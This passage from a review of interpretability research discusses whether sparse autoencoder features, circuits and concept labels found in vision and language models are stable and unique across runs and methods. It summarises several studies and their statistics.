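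Choi and colleagues then trained each method several times on two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2, and two language models. ConSDL's average agreement between runs was 0.84 for dictionaries and 0.78 for strengths. These figures are 17.6% and 35.9% higher than the average of six kinds of SAE, which works out to about 0.71 and 0.57. ConSDL beat the best competitor on each measure by only 1.9% for dictionaries and 13.3% for strengths, so its improvement in strengths is more convincing. The method also takes more computing power, and they haven't tested it on models with billions of parameters.

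### Whether there is a right dictionary to find

Some of the differences between dictionaries are in level of detail. In a small ConSDL dictionary for CLIP, one feature responded to golden retrievers. A dictionary four times as large had six related features, including ones for fur, tails, muzzle shapes and puppies. Both descriptions can be correct.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a preferred set of features, which they call atoms, may nevertheless exist. They assume that each activation is exactly a sum of a few features from a well-behaved dictionary, and that these features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. They prove that no other well-behaved dictionary can describe all activations with fewer features per input, and that any smaller one must use at least twice as many features for some input. Similarly, a single word for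 "tree beside a pavement" saves effort if a person always sees the two together, but describing a lone tree then takes an awkward phrase such as "tree beside a pavement, without the pavement".

Another theorem predicts that a small SAE finds the most common atoms and that larger ones keep these and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two models that turn text into vectors. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 features had matches in every larger SAE, up to about 131,000 features. This is good evidence that much of a dictionary doesn't depend on its size, but the other 30% of features didn't match as consistently, and the evidence comes from language models, not image classifiers. The uniqueness theorem also assumes that atoms exist and doesn't prove it.

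Another study of a language model suggests that a low stability score may make instability look more serious than it is. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none. Removing the unstable features had little effect on the model's predictions, even when they removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones.

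The unstable features also spanned similar regions of the activation space from run to run. For example, one SAE might describe a plane of activations with a horizontal and a vertical direction, and another might describe the same plane with two diagonals. Claims about the plane would then be reproducible, unlike claims about either pair of directions, because no direction in one dictionary closely matches a direction in the other. Vision models may not follow the same pattern, but Li's comparison of removals could be extended from single features to groups to find out.

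### Many circuits in a small network

Knowing the features wouldn't settle how the network combines them. The two-pixel contrast detector, for example, computes XOR (one or the other, but not both). There are several ways to compute XOR from simpler steps, including

```
(A and not B) or (B and not A)
(A or B) and not (A and B)
```

The two formulas always give the same answer, so you can't tell from the output which one a network uses. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether looking inside the network helps. They used a network with two hidden layers of three units each, which was small enough for them to examine every possible circuit.

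Méloux and colleagues first looked for parts of the network that still computed XOR perfectly with everything else removed, and found 85 of these circuits. They then tried to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logic gate. This step is ambiguous because activations are numbers rather than true or false. For example, a unit that adds A and B has an activation of 0, 1 or 2. If only 0 counts as false, the unit computes "A or B", but if 0 and 1 both count as false, it computes "A and B". They accepted an interpretation only if all its gates fitted together from the inputs to the output. The 85 circuits still had 45,543 valid interpretations, an average of 535.8 each.

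They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching the network for places that matched each algorithm's steps. To test a match for "A or B", they ran the network on two inputs, copied the corresponding activations from one run to the other, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. 159 different matches passed this causal test perfectly, including matches for both algorithms.

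When Méloux and colleagues widened their networks' hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks they trained had exactly one interpretation. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left less of the network available for alternative interpretations.

Many of the 85 circuits might differ only in unimportant ways, such as whether they include a connection that does almost nothing. Choosing the simplest circuit would remove such duplicates, but Méloux and colleagues found that this didn't narrow the explanations to one in their experiments. An image classifier handles far more varied inputs than the four combinations of A and B, which gives researchers more chances to rule explanations out. But a larger network can also contain more possible explanations.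 In a network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few small layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

### Circuits in larger models

Researchers can't list every circuit in a large network, but they can run a circuit-finding program repeatedly and compare the results. Two recent studies did this with language models and reached different conclusions.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which a model copies a word from earlier in a sequence. They varied how common the words were and used a program to extract 75 circuits from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The circuits for rare and common words contained different connections, but connections found with one kind of word also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most conditions alone recovered at least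 99% of the circuits' performance. They conclude that the program had picked different samples from a set of interchangeable circuits that all carry out the same computation.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied the method of analysis, not just the inputs. GPT-2 small had to finish a sentence with the correct one of two names. Mahale tried 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published work, and 7,561 of them produced a usable circuit. A typical pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. A fixed procedure turned each circuit into a short statement about where and how the model performs the task, and these statements differed for 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement was that the early layers produce the behaviour, and the second most common was that the late layers do.

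Mahale also found that the circuits' behaviour was almost uncorrelated, so they weren't just different samples of one mechanism. But much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. Comparing only circuits of the same size, and leaving size out of the statements, reduced the share of conflicting pairs to 27.1%. Circuits of the same size also agreed with one another more often than random circuits did, so they contained some real information.

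The two studies are compatible if interchangeable circuits arise mainly when researchers repeat one method with the same settings. Neither study includes an image classifier. The closest work on vision models is Anani and colleagues' certified circuits, which are guaranteed to be stable when the images change but not when a researcher chooses another method. Other accounts of the same weights remain possible even for the curve and dog-head circuits that researchers traced by hand in InceptionV1.

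### "Airplane" or "shiny tube with bars"

Even if everyone found the same unit, they could disagree about its name. Network dissection names a unit by choosing the best match from a fixed list of concepts. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, compares this to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument that the best explanation in a set may still be false, because the set may not contain the true one.

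People can avoid the limits of the list by looking at the highlighted regions themselves, but the same region usually fits several descriptions. Where people see an airplane, Räz suggests, the network may see a shiny tube with horizontal bars. This is a version of an older problem from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who argued that examples of a word's use don't fix what the word refers to. Only images in which the descriptions come apart can help:

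| Image | Airplane | Shiny tube with bars |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner | Yes | Yes |
| Wooden glider | Yes | No |
| Steel pipe behind a railing | No | Yes |

Unit 150 of VGG-16 was good at telling airplanes from other things in new photographs, but if most of those airplanes were also shiny tubes, a tube detector could have done about as well. Testing the unit on more airliners wouldn't settle whether it detects airplanes or shiny tubes, because airliners are both.

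The problem affects the other methods too. A feature visualisation is a single picture, but someone has to decide what it shows. Concept activation vectors let researchers choose their own examples, so they could include gliders and pipes. But the number of examples is limited in practice, and the method detects only concepts that a linear classifier can separate.

Räz proposes combining methods that fail for different reasons. If feature visualisation and concept activation vectors both point to airplanes, this should raise our confidence, since only one of them depends on optimising an image. But if nobody shows the network a steel pipe, the methods can all lead to the same wrong label. Räz also proposes synthetic datasets with labels for parts and textures as well as objects, which would address this problem more directly. Researchers could then vary shape and shine independently, much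 as colour and shape can be varied in the artificial images that Nicolson and colleagues used to test concept activation vectors.

A feature's meaning may also depend on which other features the layer contains. Räz compares this to the names of colours. In a language with few colour words, nearly all the categories have different boundaries from those in a language with many. If the features in a layer compete for limited space in a similar way, naming them one at a time may misdescribe all of them. The comparison is only an illustration, as Räz says, because colours exclude one another and form no hierarchy, whereas an image can contain fur, a paw and a dog at once.

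There is evidence that networks learn relations between concepts, such as that cats and dogs both have fur and paws. Exactly which concepts these are remains uncertain, but Räz doesn't conclude that the features are meaningless.

### Present but not used

A correctly named feature may still play no part in the network's decision. Suppose a layer has two units, one tracking the object in a photograph and the other its background, and a class score is the sum of the two activations. To make the classifier ignore backgrounds, its developers retrain only the last layer, and the weight of the background unit falls to zero. The two units haven't changed, so a linear probe can recover the background as accurately as before. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) points out that retraining the last layer, a common remedy for misleading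 correlations, changes how much each feature contributes to the output but not how easily it can be decoded.

Networks can also end up in this state through ordinary training. In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), Hermann and Lampinen trained networks on data in which more than one feature predicted the label. The networks mostly strengthened one of them, usually the one that was easiest to decode before training. They suppressed features they didn't use, sometimes including ones that predicted the label perfectly, but many suppressed features remained partly decodable. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) recounts that some networks relied more on a less predictive feature with a linear relation to the label than on a more predictive one with a nonlinear relation. Showing that a feature predicts the label therefore doesn't prove that the network uses it.

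The share of a layer's activity that a feature accounts for can be just as misleading. Suppose an easy feature *e* has a variance of 9, a hard feature *h* has a variance of 1, and the class score is *e*/3 + *h*. Both features contribute a variance of 1 to the score, but the easy one makes up 90% of the variance in the layer. Reconstructing it would therefore reduce an SAE's error nine times as much as reconstructing the hard one. *Representation biases* (2025) finds that simple features tend to dominate a layer's variance. One reason is that networks learn them first, and training a network on the hard feature beforehand narrows the gap. Another is that a nonlinear feature can spread over several patterns of activity, each accounting for little of the variance.

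A feature recovered by a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can match a true direction almost perfectly and still have no causal effect. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) compares how well SAEs recover features with the effects of intervening on those features. Up to 77% of the recovered features had no causal effect in a poorly trained SAE, compared with 9% in an excellent one. Some of that 9% had a cosine similarity of about 1.000 with the direction they were supposed to match.

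In the layer just before the class scores, researchers can check whether a direction could affect a score without running the network. Each score is a weighted sum of the activations, so a direction perpendicular to a class's weights can't change that class's score. For each dictionary, Fel and colleagues took the cosine between each class's weights and the closest direction, then averaged the cosines over the classes. For ResNet50, the average was 0.31 for a TopK SAE with 32,000 directions and 0.62 for the relaxed archetypal version. For a vision transformer, the averages were 0.29 and 0.50.

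The directions can be relevant even if the score is low. If a class's weights are an equal sum of four perpendicular features, such as fur, ears, paws and a tail, each feature has a cosine of only 0.5 with the weights, though all four matter. The score tends to be higher for features that resemble whole classes than for shared parts. Removing a feature and measuring the change in the output, as Li did, tests more directly whether the classifier uses it.

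### Agreement between runs and a true description

Nelson and colleagues regard agreement between runs as a bare minimum for interpretability. If a network has one true mechanism and two SAEs suggest different ones, at least one must be wrong. This argument holds for claims about individual features at the same level of detail. But two SAEs can both be right if one has a golden-retriever feature and the other, with a larger dictionary, has fur and tail features in its place, or if their directions differ but span the same sheet.

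Agreement alone, however, is easy to achieve. A program that ignored the data and always returned the same dictionary would have a stability of 1. Convex NMF had a stability of 0.933 on DINOv2 but explained little more than half the variation. When Choi and colleagues left out ConSDL's penalty on similar directions, the agreement between dictionaries for CLIP rose from 0.78 to 0.85, but 5,564 of the 12,288 directions were duplicates.

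Agreement is still useful evidence when researchers can't check the truth. In the synthetic experiments of Choi and colleagues, agreement correlated with recovery of the truth at 0.90 for the dictionary and 0.99 for the strengths. They caution that agreement alone doesn't show that a method has found the truth. Their synthetic activations were also sums of a few directions. If a vision model represents some features as curves or more complex shapes, different SAEs could agree on the same straight-line approximation.

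### When several explanations will do

Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation may not have to be unique. Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics describe a moving object using different basic quantities, but make identical predictions. On this pragmatic view, an explanation of a network is good enough if it lets people predict or control what the network does. Suppose one dictionary has a single feature for snow and another has separate features for snowy slopes and snowy roofs. Someone could use either one to predict correctly that removing the snow from a photograph will lower the score for "ski resort". They can use either to check whether the classifier depends on snow, but they shouldn't conclude from the first that the network has exactly one snow feature.

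Whether a feature-level explanation is enough depends on its purpose. Mahale's statements follow the form of the technical documentation that the European Union's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. An audit is of little use if two competent auditors can examine the same model and one attributes a behaviour to its early layers while the other attributes it to the late ones. Mahale therefore proposes accepting such evidence only if a large majority of reasonable analyses, such as 80% or more, lead to the same statement. For GPT-2, 41% of the analyses led to the most common statement.

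Researchers can also look for what the explanations have in common. Makou and colleagues recommend repeating a circuit search and keeping the connections that appear in most runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from many SAEs and initialized a new SAE with those that recurred most often. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed GPT-2's activations almost as well as an ordinary one and contained more stable features.
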